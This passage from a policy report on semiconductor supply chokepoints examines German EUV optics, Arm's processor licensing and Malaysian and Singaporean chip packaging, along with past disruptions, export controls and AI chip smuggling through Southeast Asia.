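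The forecasts for China differ in large part because they are for different milestones. Patel and the project's insiders point to about 2030 for the first few machines or the first working chips, while the Korean experts point to the late 2030s or beyond. Ahn accepts that a one-off demonstration is possible but doubts that China can build a machine for high-volume manufacturing within ten years. ASML had a prototype in 2001 and research partners began installing machines in 2006, but Samsung and TSMC did not introduce the first commercial EUV processes until 2018 and 2019. China should be faster because some of its engineers have done this work before.

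A newcomer without Zeiss's help would therefore probably need about five years to build a first working machine and ten or more to produce machines in quantity. Japanese firms working with ASML might be faster than China, but they would probably still need several years. By the same calculation as for the laser, a five-year stoppage of new EUV machines would lose the equivalent of 35.5 months of present output, and a ten-year stoppage about 142 months. The mirrors are much harder to do without than the other German input, the laser, whose three-year replacement would lose 12.8 months.

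### The Berlin fire

Neither Zeiss nor Trumpf has cut ASML off, so there is no direct evidence of what would happen if either did. The closest evidence comes from a January 2022 fire at a Berlin plant that ASML acquired when it bought Berliner Glas in 2020. The plant's products include the clamps that hold a wafer in place during exposure.

The trade publication Data Center Dynamics reported that the fire affected about 200 square metres and that Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, called the damage significant. The fire hit part of the area where the plant makes clamps for EUV machines. Four days later, ASML (2022) announced that it had restarted production of DUV components but was still working out a recovery plan for the EUV clamps. By the time it presented its annual results later that month, it expected no significant effect on the year's output. Wennink credited staff in Berlin,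 the Netherlands and Connecticut.

ASML shipped 54 EUV machines in 2022, according to a summary of its results in *ASML Holding N.V. Q4 FY2022 Earnings Call*. Its sales grew by 14 percent, less than the 20 percent it had forecast after the fire. This shortfall is a poor measure of lost production, because ASML had recognised revenue from only 40 of the 54 machines.

This is about what one would expect for a machine part. At a rate of 65 EUV machines a year, a month without deliveries from ASML would leave chipmakers five or six machines short, or about 2 percent of a fleet of around 280. ASML could make up the difference later.

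We can learn much less from the fire about a long interruption at Zeiss. It damaged part of the production area for one module, in a plant that ASML owned, and engineers at other ASML sites could help. Zeiss makes its optical columns at two locations, and some of the mirrors take a year to make. If a fire destroyed the equipment that measures them, Zeiss might have to rebuild that equipment before finishing another High-NA column. An export ban would differ from a fire because Zeiss could keep working normally while ASML received nothing.

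### Does Dutch membership cover Germany?

The nested-supplier argument works for complete EUV machines. ASML needs a Dutch licence to export them, and it told Reuters it had never sold one to a customer in China. As long as Zeiss delivers its columns only to ASML, the Dutch government can keep them from a forbidden buyer without Berlin's help. This is indirect coverage, in which a coalition controls a non-member's product through a member's firm.

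However, the exclusive arrangement is a contract between two companies, and they could change it. If Zeiss agreed to sell columns to a Chinese machine builder, the shipment would leave from Germany, where Dutch licensing does not apply. Zeiss has little reason to do this, because it would risk €4.4 billion a year from ASML for a customer that has not yet made a chip. A coalition could probably accept that risk, but it would be relying on Zeiss's commercial interests as well as on Dutch law.

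A bigger gap is that many German products never go through the Netherlands. Zeiss sells equipment for inspecting and repairing masks directly to the companies that make and use them. Trumpf sells industrial lasers worldwide, along with power supplies for the plasma in etching and deposition tools. These products matter to anyone trying to build an EUV industry from scratch. Ahn points out that masks, photoresists and pellicles (the thin films that protect masks from dust) all have to work smoothly with the machine, which takes decades of accumulated know-how. A denial coalition that covered only ASML's machines would leave a Chinese programme free to ask German firms for help with everything around them.

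Expertise is even harder to control from The Hague. Reuters' sources thought the Shenzhen team could hardly have built its prototype without the ASML veterans. China offered specialists working abroad signing bonuses that started at 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000), and the recruits included ASML's former head of light source technology. ASML has confidentiality agreements with its staff but has trouble enforcing them across borders, and European privacy laws limit how far it can track former employees. In 2019 it won an $845 million judgment against a former engineer, who filed for bankruptcy and kept working in Beijing.

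The Chinese project now needs optics most, so a retired Zeiss engineer could be worth more to it than another from ASML. The Dutch government is developing rules that would require "knowledge institutions" to screen people before giving them access to sensitive technology, but it cannot impose them on a German university or on Zeiss. Dutch membership therefore gives a coalition very little control over German know-how.

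The argument about nested suppliers applies even less if Germany decides to stop supplying ASML, because it concerns where the optics go after they reach the Netherlands, and a German ban would keep them from getting there. EU law leaves most trade between member states free of export licences, but a determined government could try to use the law's national security exceptions. ASML would then have only the optics already in stock. Its advance payments would not help much, because they finance columns still under construction at Zeiss.

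A German ban could also reduce the number of working machines. The collector faces the tin plasma directly, and the hydrogen does not keep it perfectly clean, so chipmakers need replacements from time to time. Zeiss is ASML's only source of collectors. ASML could clean and reuse some old ones, so the fleet would shrink gradually, as in the earlier example of withheld spare parts.

Such a ban is unlikely. It would deprive Zeiss SMT of its only customer for optical columns and endanger thousands of German jobs and a technology that the German government helped pay for. It would happen only after a serious break between Germany and its allies. But a supply club exists to protect its members against such unlikely events, and the Dutch can't provide that protection. Germany has joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply club.

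Germany would also be useful in a limits agreement, because inspectors could use Zeiss's shipments to check ASML's count of new EUV machines. Each machine needs one set of projection optics, and Zeiss sells them only to ASML. The number of sets Zeiss ships, plus any ASML already had in stock, therefore limits how many machines ASML can build. If Zeiss had delivered 70 sets and ASML declared 65 machines, ASML would have to show inspectors the other five sets. If Germany were outside the agreement, inspectors would have no right to enter Zeiss's sites in Oberkochen or Wetzlar, and they would have to take the number of sets from ASML's own books.

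## The United Kingdom: Arm's processor architectures

Arm delivers a processor design once, as computer files, and the customer can then have millions of chips made from it, whereas Zeiss has to ship a new set of mirrors for every EUV machine that ASML builds. A British government using Arm as a chokepoint could therefore keep Arm's next designs from existing customers, but could take away little of what they already have.

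### What Arm sells

Arm's basic product is its instruction set architecture, which defines the commands a processor can carry out and how programs encode them. Typical commands load a number from memory, add two numbers, or jump to another part of the program if a result is zero. Engineers can choose the circuits that carry out these commands, so two processors with quite different circuits can run the same program if both follow the same architecture.

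Arm also designs circuits. A core is the part of a processor that carries out commands, and a server chip can have more than a hundred of them. Arm offers ready-made cores and larger blocks, called compute subsystems, that combine cores with the circuits around them. Since March 2026 it has also sold finished chips.

A core licence, which Arm calls an implementation licence, lets a customer put Arm's ready-made core into its own chip. An architecture licence lets a customer design its own cores that run Arm's instruction set. Arm (2026) lists this second option as a business risk in its annual filing for American investors, because customers who design their own cores pay it less. NVIDIA used Arm's Neoverse V2 cores in its Grace processor but designed its own cores for Grace's successor, Vera.

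Customers usually pay for the licence and then pay a royalty on every chip they ship. Royalties brought in $715 million of Arm's $1.29 billion revenue in the quarter to June 2026. Much of this money still comes from phones. More than 99 percent of the smartphones sold in the year to March contained Arm processors, according to Arm's *Annual Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* (2026).

If Arm stopped granting licences, customers' remaining rights would depend on their contracts. Arm's licences cover specific applications and run for either a finite or a perpetual term. Some work like subscriptions, with access to a library of current and future designs for as long as the contract lasts. A customer with a perpetual licence could keep using what it had already received, but one with a finite licence would eventually have to renew it.

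Arm has tried to take technology back from a licensee, so far without success. Nuvia, an American start-up, was designing its own cores under an Arm architecture licence when Qualcomm bought it. Arm terminated the licence in March 2022, saying Nuvia had not obtained its consent to transfer the agreement. It then sued in Delaware to make both companies destroy the technology Nuvia had developed under the licence and stop using it. In December 2024 a jury found that Qualcomm's own Arm licence covered certain technology in the dispute and that Qualcomm had not breached Nuvia's agreement. The jurors could not agree on whether Nuvia had breached it. The court decided that question against Arm in September 2025, and Arm appealed.

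Qualcomm had its own licence to fall back on, so a customer without one might do worse. But Arm needed more than three years to get a judgment in an American court, and Qualcomm had every reason to respect the result. It would probably be harder to make a Chinese licensee comply. An export ban mainly stops new deliveries and isn't designed to make a licensee stop using what it already has.

### The processor beside the accelerator

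In an AI server, the CPU is the general-purpose processor that runs the operating system, fetches and prepares data, and sends work to the accelerators. When an AI agent runs a program or searches a database, the CPU usually does that work too. The accelerators can't work without a CPU, but it doesn't have to use Arm's architecture.

A growing number of AI systems use Arm-based CPUs. Arm (2026) told shareholders in July that NVIDIA's Arm-based Vera had entered full production and would be the CPU for NVIDIA's next generation of AI systems. Google uses its Arm-based Axion processor as the host for its latest TPUs, the accelerators it designs for its own data centres. Amazon has agreed to supply Meta with tens of millions of cores of its Graviton5 processor for AI agents, and Microsoft has expanded its cloud service based on Cobalt 200, which uses an Arm compute subsystem. The Amazon and Microsoft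 examples are weaker evidence of dependence on Arm, because these processors also do ordinary cloud computing without accelerators.

According to the market research firm IDC, whose figures Arm cites, spending on Arm-based servers with accelerators nearly doubled in two quarters and overtook spending on those based on x86, the older architecture used in Intel and AMD processors. IDC's comparison probably exaggerates Arm's importance, because accelerators account for most of such a server's price. When NVIDIA pairs its most expensive products with an Arm CPU, their whole price presumably counts as Arm-based spending. Arm's own count of cores avoids this problem and also shows rapid growth. Customers took six years to ship the first billion cores from Neoverse, Arm's data-centre line, and nine months to ship the latest 500 million, about four times the earlier average rate.

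Arm's first chip of its own, the AGI CPU, is also for data centres. Arm (2026) announced it in March, with Meta as lead partner. The Decoder reports that it has up to 136 cores, that TSMC makes it on a 3-nanometre process, and that OpenAI and Cerebras are also partners. Meta plans to use the chip alongside its own accelerator. By July customers wanted more than $2 billion worth over two financial years, but Arm had secured manufacturing capacity for only half of that. IDC expects almost $500 billion of spending on AI infrastructure in 2026, so even $1 billion a year would be about 0.2 percent of that spending, and for now Arm's designs matter much more than its chips.

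### x86, RISC-V and the cost of moving

x86 is the obvious substitute. Intel and AMD already sell x86 server processors in large numbers, and Arm acknowledges that x86 has a large, well-established customer base in data centres and a broad range of software. A cloud company that lost access to Arm would in many cases be going back to the architecture its programs were first written for.

Switching from Arm to x86 processors would also increase electricity use. Arm, which has an interest in the comparison, says Vera is twice as energy-efficient as comparable x86 systems. If that is right, and if CPUs use a tenth of an AI server's power (an assumed but plausible share), replacing them with x86 processors that need twice as much power would raise the server's consumption by 10 percent. That would be expensive for a large data centre, but it wouldn't stop anyone from training a model.

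The hardware would also need changes. NVIDIA connects its Arm CPUs to its accelerators with its own fast link, and an x86 processor would need a compatible connection to match its speed. NVIDIA and Intel agreed in 2025 to develop such processors, and NVIDIA's accelerators already work in ordinary x86 servers over slower connections. Manufacturing capacity might be less of a problem than it seems, because TSMC makes both AMD's leading processors and many Arm-based ones, and could give AMD some of the wafers that Arm's customers no longer needed.

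RISC-V is an open architecture that anyone can use without paying for a licence, so no company or government can withhold it the way the UK could withhold Arm's designs. But only the specification is free. Someone still has to design a fast core, and Arm says its own products generally take five or more years to get from initial design into customers' devices. RISC-V also has less server software than Arm. Many of Arm's customers support RISC-V anyway, and in 2023 a group of Arm's customers and competitors announced a joint venture to speed up its adoption, starting with cars.

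To move most programs to another architecture, engineers recompile the source code and test the result. They have to rewrite any parts that were tuned by hand for the old architecture's instructions, and they need new versions of any library that exists only in compiled form. The code for an AI model's main calculations runs on the accelerator, so most of it doesn't have to change when the CPU does. According to Arm's filing, customers rarely change architecture before the next generation of a product.

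AI may be making it cheaper to move software between architectures. Arm warns investors that competitors could use AI tools to quickly convert software written for its architecture. These tools help Arm when a customer wants to leave x86, but they weaken any threat to withhold Arm's designs, because that threat depends on it being expensive to leave Arm.

x86 and RISC-V suit different buyers. Intel and AMD are American, so a coalition that includes the United States would have x86 whatever the UK did. China cannot count on buying the best x86 processors, which makes RISC-V more important there. A British refusal would thus do little lasting damage to an American-led coalition, while in China it could cost buyers several years of progress in CPUs.

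### What a cut-off would stop, and when

If Arm stopped delivering anything to a customer but existing licences stayed in force, the effect would depend on how far along a chip was and which licence the customer had.

| Stage of the chip | Customer with a core licence | Customer with an architecture licence |
|---|---|---|
| In production | The foundry keeps making it, but Arm's technical support and bug fixes stop | The foundry keeps making it, and the customer can correct its own cores |
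| In design | The customer can finish with cores it has already received, but not with one it was still waiting for | The customer can finish its own cores to the version of the architecture it has |
| Later generations | The customer must reuse ageing cores or move to x86 or RISC-V | The customer can keep improving its cores, but without Arm's new commands |

Nothing in the first row would reduce the supply of chips in the short term, because TSMC doesn't need Arm's help to keep making a processor whose files it already has. Under the second row, a customer might have to redesign a chip. Lasting damage appears only in the third row, mainly for companies that rely on Arm's cores because they have no team that could design a competitive one.

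In the earlier formula for lost output, *s* × max(0, *R* − *B*), *B* was the time that stocks would last. A design doesn't run out, so the nearest equivalent here is the time until the old design falls too far behind to be worth making. If half of AI servers depend on Arm (*s* = 0.5), changing to x86 takes two years (*R* = 24 months), and the current processors stay competitive for two years (*B* = 24 months), the loss is zero. If they stay competitive for only one year, the loss is 0.5 × (24 − 12) = 6 months, which is an overestimate because an outdated CPU can still run a server. Both results are far below the 35.5 months for a five-year stoppage of Zeiss's mirrors.

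The UK's leverage comes from Arm's future designs, because a licence already delivered is hard to take back. This makes Arm awkward to use as a threat. Customers would have a reason to start switching to another architecture as soon as the threat became credible, and Arm would begin losing business soon after. The harm to customers would come years later, when many of them had finished switching.

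A seller can withhold each finished chip, so if Arm's sales of its own processors grow, the UK may gain more immediate control over some buyers. However, TSMC makes those chips in Taiwan, so Taiwan could also block their supply.

### Alibaba and the Neoverse V cores

Arm has already withheld designs from a Chinese company, though only its fastest ones. In December 2022 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba could not obtain Arm's Neoverse V cores. According to a Reuters account of the story carried by Rappler, Arm had concluded that the United States and Britain would not approve an export licence because the cores' performance was too high. This was the first known case of Arm deciding that it could not export its most advanced designs to China. The reporting relied on unnamed sources, but Arm's later filings confirm the restriction.

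Clarke's *ARM declines to license Neoverse V series to Alibaba* explains that Arm divides its data centre cores into a V series for performance, an N series for energy efficiency and an E series for throughput, the total amount of data handled. Arm's refusal to license cores to Alibaba concerned only the V series. Tom's Hardware's *China's Access to Arm's Advanced Chip Designs Limited by U.S. Export Controls* names Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, as one of the companies affected.

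Silicon UK's *ARM Refuses To Sell Advanced Chip Designs To Alibaba* reports that the cores fell under both the two-month-old American controls of October 2022 and the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 countries agree on controls for goods with both civilian and military uses. Each member applies these controls through its own law, so Arm needed a British licence as well as an American one. Arm reportedly expected a refusal and did not apply for either. It told the Chinese outlet TMTPost that it had to obey export controls wherever it operated (Sun, 2022, *Alibaba Denied Access to Advanced Chips of British Chip Firm Arm*).

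Alibaba still had its own Arm-based server chip, the Yitian 710, which it had introduced in 2021, and T-Head also designs RISC-V cores. Huawei designs its own server cores for Arm's architecture. Other Chinese customers could license slower cores from Arm. In its 2026 filing, Arm still says that the V series needs American and British licences for China, and that it has met demand there with cores that fall below the performance thresholds but are still "a compelling solution". Some customers presumably prefer a slower core that they can be sure of getting, because nobody can predict how long a licence will take.

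A slower core matters less in a server than in a laptop. Many server tasks divide easily into parts, so a designer can make up for slower cores by using more of them, though this takes more silicon and power. Extra cores don't help with a task that one core has to finish quickly.

Arm says the restrictions have had no material effect on its business. Its revenue from China rose by 17 percent in the year to March 2026, although China's share of its revenue fell from 22 percent to 18 percent over two years. The restrictions seem to have kept the best designs out of China without making Chinese companies give up Arm, but Arm sees a longer-term risk that they will. China's current five-year plan stresses self-sufficiency in semiconductors, and Arm expects Chinese firms to develop more of their own technology, partly because they fear further American or British restrictions.

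Arm's new chip, the AGI CPU, uses Neoverse V3 cores, according to HotHardware. Arm told shareholders in July that its new customers included several in the United States and China. Deliveries to China would presumably need an export licence or a version of the chip that stays below the export-control thresholds.

### Who controls Arm

Arm is incorporated under English law and has its registered office in Cambridge. Its shares have traded on Nasdaq in the United States since September 2023, and a substantial part of its assets and employees are also there. The Japanese group SoftBank ultimately controls Arm. At the time of the listing, Arm expected SoftBank to keep about 90.6 percent of the shares. In April 2026 Arm's chief executive, Rene Haas, also took on a part-time job running SoftBank Group International, which manages some of SoftBank's other companies.

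SoftBank can shape Arm's commercial strategy and could press Arm to drop a customer, but it can't authorise Arm to export a controlled design from Britain, however much of Arm it owns. In its export policy, Arm (2022) describes itself as a UK-headquartered company and promises to comply with all applicable controls. British and American controls applied in the Alibaba case, and Japan had no reported part in the decision.

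In China, Arm works through a separate company, Arm China, which has exclusive rights to sublicense some of Arm's designs there. A SoftBank-controlled company owns about 48 percent of Arm China, the Chinese investment firm HOPU indirectly owns about 35 percent, and other Chinese parties own the rest. Arm's indirect stake is 4.8 percent. SoftBank's side appoints a minority of the directors, and neither SoftBank nor Arm controls Arm China.

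This arrangement shows how hard it would be to recall a design. Even if Britain banned all further deliveries, the designs already in China would stay there. Arm China holds, or has access to, important Arm technology on its own computer systems. Its contract forbids it to develop processor cores and requires it to protect the technology, but Arm admits that it has limited means of checking compliance. Arm has had trouble in the past getting accurate information from Arm China and enforcing its right to an audit, though it believes it has resolved the causes.

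British membership would mainly give a denial coalition a second set of controls on Arm's future high-end cores. American rules already require a licence for the V series, so the United States could keep blocking those cores for as long as its law applied to them. British controls would also cover any design that Arm managed to keep outside American jurisdiction, and would stay in force if the United States relaxed its own.

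In a limits agreement, Arm's royalty records could be more useful than its power to refuse a licence. Licensees report the chips on which they owe royalties, and inspectors could compare those reports with the number of AI servers a company declared. If a company reported 100,000 host processors and its servers used one for every two accelerators, it should have about 200,000 accelerators, and it would need to explain a declaration of 120,000. The check would be rough, because some of the processors might be spares or do ordinary computing, and it would miss x86 servers.

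## Malaysia and Singapore: packaging, testing and shipment

Chips must be packaged and tested before they can be used. Malaysia and Singapore have many plants that do this work, most of them foreign-owned. Both countries also lie on the trade routes that carry finished chips and servers to buyers, so a coalition that could manage without their factories might still need their customs officers to check shipments.

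### From wafer to packaged chip

A finished wafer carries hundreds or thousands of dies, and some don't work. A probe machine lowers fine needles onto each die's contacts, runs a short electrical test and records the failures. Another machine thins the wafer by grinding its back, and a saw or laser then cuts it into separate dies. A robot glues each good die to a metal frame or a small circuit board called a substrate.

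The die now needs electrical connections. In cheaper packages, a machine called a wire bonder joins the die's contacts to the frame with gold or copper wires thinner than a hair. Processors usually need more connections than wires around the edge can provide, so dots of solder cover the whole face of the die. The plant turns the die upside down and melts the solder onto the substrate. It then seals the chip in plastic or under a metal lid and tests it again, sometimes while running it hot for hours so that weak chips fail before a customer gets them.

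Hillrichs and Wölfl describe this work as highly automated. Companies can do it in another country by buying the same machines from the same suppliers, and many have done so.

### Advanced packaging and stacked memory

An AI processor exchanges far more data with its memory than the connections in an ordinary package can carry, so advanced packaging links the processor and memory with thousands of much finer connections.

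To make a stack of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the manufacturer etches thousands of narrow vertical holes into each memory die and fills them with copper so signals can pass straight through the silicon. It grinds the dies to a thickness of a few hundredths of a millimetre, places 12 or 16 of them on a base die, and joins the layers with microscopic solder bumps. Resin fills the gaps. One bad joint can ruin the stack, so small differences in skill have a large effect on how many stacks work. If each of 12 layers goes on correctly 99 percent of the time, about 89 percent of the stacks work (0.99¹² ≈ 0.89), but at 95 percent per layer, only about 54 percent do.

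The packaging plant then has to connect the stacks to the processor. TSMC's CoWoS process puts them all on one wide silicon interposer. Intel's alternative, EMIB, uses small silicon bridges, placed in the substrate only where two dies need to exchange data. 권 (2026), in *인텔 "메모리 3사 HBM 검증 완료"…2027년 'EMIB-T' 본격 양산*, notes that this saves money and makes larger packages easier. A newer version, EMIB-T, also sends power up through the bridges. Intel has used it for a package 120 millimetres square with 20 bridges, compared with 12 in a package 80 millimetres square. The larger package has 2.25 times the area, which leaves room for more processors and memory.

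Mistakes at this stage are expensive. Suppose an accelerator has two processor dies and eight memory stacks, and each of the ten parts attaches correctly 99 percent of the time. About 90 percent of the packages will work. A newcomer who manages 95 percent per part would throw away about 40 percent of its packages, each containing tens of thousands of dollars' worth of good parts. A newcomer therefore needs more than the right machines, whereas buying the machines is more or less enough for a wire-bonding plant.

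### What Malaysia and Singapore do now

Malaysia and Singapore do a great deal of chip packaging, but they have hardly any part yet in packaging leading accelerators or stacking HBM. TSMC and its Taiwanese partners package most of these accelerators in Taiwan. SK Hynix and Samsung stack their HBM in South Korea, and Micron has so far stacked most of its own in Taiwan.

Sources usually put Malaysia's share of world assembly, testing and packaging at 13 percent. Kaohoon International's *Malaysia’s Manufacturing Capability Attracts Investment from Major Chipmakers* traces the figure, through CNBC, to the Malaysian Investment Development Authority, a government agency whose job is to attract factories. Malaysia's deputy prime minister was already using the figure in May 2023, according to SemiMedia's *Malaysia aims to account for 15% of the global semiconductor market* (2023).

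It is also unclear what the 13 percent is a share of. Business Sweden's *5.6 Billion USD National Semiconductor Strategy* applies it to all of the world's packaging and testing capacity, while go-international, an Austrian export promotion programme, applies it only to outsourced capacity. Outsourced capacity excludes plants that chipmakers run for themselves, such as the large ones Intel and Infineon have in Malaysia. The evidence probably doesn't support a more precise figure than "somewhere around a tenth".

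The figure means very little for AI accelerators because it covers all kinds of chips. Z2Data's *Which Countries Does the World Rely On for Chip Assembly & Packaging?* places Malaysia among the top five countries for packaging analog chips, such as those that read sensors or regulate power, though it counts types of part rather than units.

Malaysia's best chance of a larger role in AI is Intel's complex in Penang. TrendForce (2025) reported that a shortage of TSMC's CoWoS packaging first brought customers to Intel's alternative, EMIB, though Intel says they now come for the technology. In November 2026 Microsoft became the first company to commit publicly to EMIB, according to Shilov's *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer* (2026). GeekRadar's *Intel’s 120 mm AI package makes room for memory from three suppliers* (2026) reports that Intel has also tested HBM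 from all three major makers for its large package and has begun making the first batches. Intel has yet to show that it can assemble these packages in volume.

It is less certain how much of this work Penang will do and when. CRN Asia's *Intel's Malaysian packaging complex set for first-phase operations this year* (2026) calls the complex "long-delayed" and describes a restructuring at Intel that put it in doubt. TrendForce reports that the complex was 99 percent complete in late 2025, and it was still at 99 percent in December 2026. That figure covers only the building, and Intel plans to spend about $2.7 billion on equipment and automation there over two years from 2027. A neighbouring plant, PG18, began initial operation in 2026.

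Singapore's main project is Micron's $7 billion plant for packaging HBM. Micron broke ground in January 2025 and planned to start operations in 2026. The first machine arrived on 19 November 2026, and DIGITIMES's *美光新加坡HBM先進封裝廠首部機台移入 2027年初首批產出* (2026) puts the first output in early 2027. The plant will depend on imports for its main input, memory dies, because Micron's existing factories in Singapore make flash storage and the dies for HBM come mostly from Japan and Taiwan.

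| Plant | Work | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Intel's older plants, Penang and Kulim (Malaysia) | Conventional assembly and testing | Operating |
| Intel PG18, Penang | Assembly and testing | Initial operation, official opening in January 2027 |
| Intel advanced packaging factory, Penang | EMIB, and stacking dies on top of one another | Building almost finished, most equipment still to come |
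| NXP, Malaysia | Conventional assembly and testing | Under construction since August 2026 |
| AT&S, Kedah (Malaysia) | Cores for chip substrates | Expansion planned |
| Micron, Singapore | Stacking and packaging HBM | Installing machines, first output due in early 2027 |

NXP, a Dutch chipmaker, is adding about 500,000 square feet of production space in Malaysia, according to Evertiq's *NXP breaks ground on assembly and test factory in Malaysia* (2026). AT&S, an Austrian firm, plans to spend €1.5 billion to €2 billion on an expansion supported by long-term commitments from its customer AMD, according to Xinhua's *Malaysian PM lauds AT&S investment amid AI demand surge* (2026). Malaysia's government is also putting 185 million ringgit into a project to help domestic firms learn advanced packaging, according to The Star's *RM185mil to drive advanced chip packaging* (2026). That is well under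 one percent of what Micron is spending on a single plant, so it will pay for training and trial lines at most.

Singapore also makes machines for packaging plants. ASMPT has its headquarters there and sells bonders for ordinary packages and HBM. Kulicke & Soffa, the leading maker of wire bonders, began as an American company and now runs its business from Singapore. Applied Materials builds some of its chipmaking tools there. Singapore's government estimates that the country produces about a fifth of the world's semiconductor equipment. Much of this equipment could be replaced in time, because Hanmi in South Korea and Besi in the Netherlands also make advanced bonders. If Singapore stopped supplying machines, those already in factories would keep running, as lithography machines would if their supply stopped.

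### Malaysia's closures in 2021

Malaysia lost a good part of its packaging output without warning in 2021. On 1 June the government began a nationwide lockdown against Covid-19. Electronics plants could stay open with up to 60 percent of their workers, but outbreaks closed some of them. STMicroelectronics shut parts of its plant in Muar that summer, and Infineon had to suspend work in Melaka. In September the packaging contractor Unisem closed its plants in Ipoh for a week after three employees died.

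Carmakers cut production within weeks. Ford stopped making F-150 pickup trucks in Kansas City for a week in late August and blamed a chip-related shortage caused by the pandemic in Malaysia. Toyota cut its planned worldwide production for September by 40 percent, mainly because of closures among suppliers in Southeast Asia. Chips had been scarce since the winter, so nobody can say exactly how many of the lost cars were due to the disruption in Malaysia.

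Very little of the packaging work moved. Plants in other countries were already full, and buyers of new wire bonders had to wait many months for delivery. Car chips also need new approval if their packaging moves to another site. The usual tests include running samples hot for 1,000 hours, which takes six weeks. Under industry rules, a supplier also normally gives customers 90 days' notice before shipping a changed product. If a chipmaker had started the move on the day its Malaysian plant closed, that plant would probably have reopened before the new site delivered its first approved chips.

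So firms waited. From mid-August the government let factories run at full strength if at least 80 percent of their staff had been vaccinated, and output recovered when the workers came back. The episode is good evidence that a packaging stoppage can hurt customers quickly, but weak evidence of how long replacement takes, because hardly anyone tried it.

### The Nexperia dispute

Nexperia, a Dutch company under Chinese ownership, makes more than 100 billion simple chips a year, such as diodes and single transistors. It produces many of the wafers in Germany and Britain. It used to package about 70 percent of its products in China, mostly at its own plant in Dongguan.

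On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government took powers to block decisions at Nexperia, fearing that the company's owner, Wingtech, would move production and technology out of Europe. Four days later China banned Nexperia's Chinese unit from exporting finished chips, though the unit could still import wafers from Europe.

The complete ban lasted about five weeks. Honda stopped its plant in Celaya, Mexico, on 28 October, reduced production in the United States and Canada, and later estimated the loss at about 110,000 vehicles. China began to allow shipments again in early November, after talks between the American and Chinese presidents. Supply did not return to normal, however, because Nexperia's headquarters had meanwhile stopped sending wafers to Dongguan in a dispute over payment and control.

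This time firms did try to move the work. Some carmakers bought equivalent parts from Nexperia's competitors. Nexperia also has smaller packaging plants in Malaysia and the Philippines. Its Chinese unit accused the Dutch headquarters of planning to spend $300 million on the Malaysian plant and to get 90 percent of production out of China by mid-2026. If that was the plan, Nexperia's managers thought they could replace most of a huge packaging operation in eight or nine months, starting from a plant they already owned. Meanwhile, the Chinese unit looked for Chinese wafers to replace those it got from the rest of the company.

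Malaysia gained from this dispute because its plants were the obvious alternative to those in China. If Malaysia's own plants stopped, work would presumably go to the Philippines, Vietnam or Thailand.

### How far this evidence applies to AI chips

Nexperia's parts cost a few cents each and come in standard shapes, so a buyer can often get the same part from another supplier. Accelerators have no off-the-shelf substitute, because the designer and the packaging company develop each package together. Moving from CoWoS to EMIB means redesigning the package, so a nine-month estimate for diodes is far too optimistic for accelerators.

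The construction schedules of new plants are a better guide to replacement time. If Micron keeps to its current date, its Singapore plant will go from groundbreaking to first output in two years, and reaching full volume will take longer. Voltgrid News' *Half of Six AI Packaging Plants Target 2029* (2026) lists six new plants for AI packaging and substrates, from Micron, Amkor, SK Hynix, Ibiden, Samsung and a partner of TSMC. Three have a 2029 target, and SK Hynix's has slipped by a year. DIGITIMES also gives 2029 for TSMC's own packaging plant in the United States. These firms already know the process and have ample money, so two to four years looks like a fair estimate for a new replacement site. Adding machines to an existing site is quicker, as TSMC showed by expanding CoWoS capacity nearly fivefold in two years.

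Existing sites elsewhere would protect Intel's customers if Penang failed. Intel has done advanced packaging in New Mexico since January 2024, according to Tom's Hardware, and has set up EMIB at a plant in South Korea owned by the contractor Amkor, according to TrendForce. Because the same process runs in three countries, Intel could move some orders without a redesign. The number would depend on spare capacity, and no advanced packaging company has much at the moment.

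Micron's Singapore plant will matter more to the company than to the world's supply of HBM. Even if Micron packaged all its HBM there, the plant would account for only 18 percent of the market, which is Micron's total share. In the earlier formula for lost output, *s* would therefore be at most 0.18, and probably much less while Micron keeps its lines in Taiwan.

The evidence from ordinary chips applies directly to AI servers in one respect, because each server contains hundreds of cheap chips that control power, fans and signals, and a missing one can hold up a server just as it held up Ford's trucks. But server makers are better placed than carmakers to get scarce parts. A firm about to ship a $300,000 server can easily pay $10 for a transistor that normally costs ten cents, while most of its competitors for that transistor can't. In a repeat of the 2021 shortage, AI companies would probably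 get their chips and other buyers would go short.

### Diversion

The United States does not need Malaysian packaging to make AI chips today, but the shipment of finished products through Malaysia and Singapore is a problem for it.

Diversion means delivering controlled goods to a forbidden buyer, often through a third country. In a typical scheme, a company in Singapore or Malaysia, sometimes only a few months old, orders AI servers and declares that it will use them itself. The seller checks the declaration, in which the only false statement is the name of the final user, and ships the goods legally. Somebody at the destination then repacks the servers, describes them as something harmless and sends them on to China.

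Singapore's trade figures overstate the problem. In the year to January 2025, NVIDIA billed customers in Singapore for $23.7 billion, or 18 percent of its revenue, but less than 2 percent of its revenue came from products it shipped there. Large companies often pay their bills through Singapore while the servers go directly to data centres elsewhere. Still, 2 percent of NVIDIA's revenue that year was $2.6 billion, and trade on that scale could easily conceal a smuggling operation.

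Nobody knows how many AI chips smugglers bring into China. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated in 2025 that the total for 2024 was between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with 140,000 as their middle estimate. The main thing we can infer from such a wide range is that the authorities catch few of the shipments.

In August 2025 American prosecutors charged two people in California with exporting NVIDIA chips through freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia. The supposed customers there had apparently never paid for anything, and the money had come from companies in Hong Kong and mainland China. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people connected with the server maker Supermicro, alleging that servers went to China through a company in Southeast Asia and that the group had set up dummy servers to deceive inspectors. If that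 allegation is true, inspectors have to switch the machines on to detect this kind of fraud, because counting boxes in a warehouse will not reveal it.

### Malaysia's permit rule

On 14 July 2025 Malaysia's trade ministry began requiring a strategic trade permit to export high-performance AI chips of American origin from Malaysia or move them through the country. Ten days earlier, Bloomberg had reported that Washington was drafting limits on AI chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand because of smuggling, so the ministry had a strong reason to act.

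The rule relies on a catch-all clause in Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act of 2010. The clause covers goods that are not on the official control list. A trader who knows or has reason to suspect that such goods are for a prohibited use must notify the authorities at least 30 days before the goods leave. The ministry said the measure was meant to close a gap while it considered adding AI chips to the list.

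Before July 2025, a person who sent an NVIDIA server from Penang to Shenzhen broke American law but not necessarily Malaysian law. Malaysian customs had little reason to look for such shipments and might have had no grounds for holding one it found. Now customs can stop a shipment because it lacks a permit. Permit applications also record who is sending what to whom. If Malaysia shared them, American investigators could compare them with the sellers' records.

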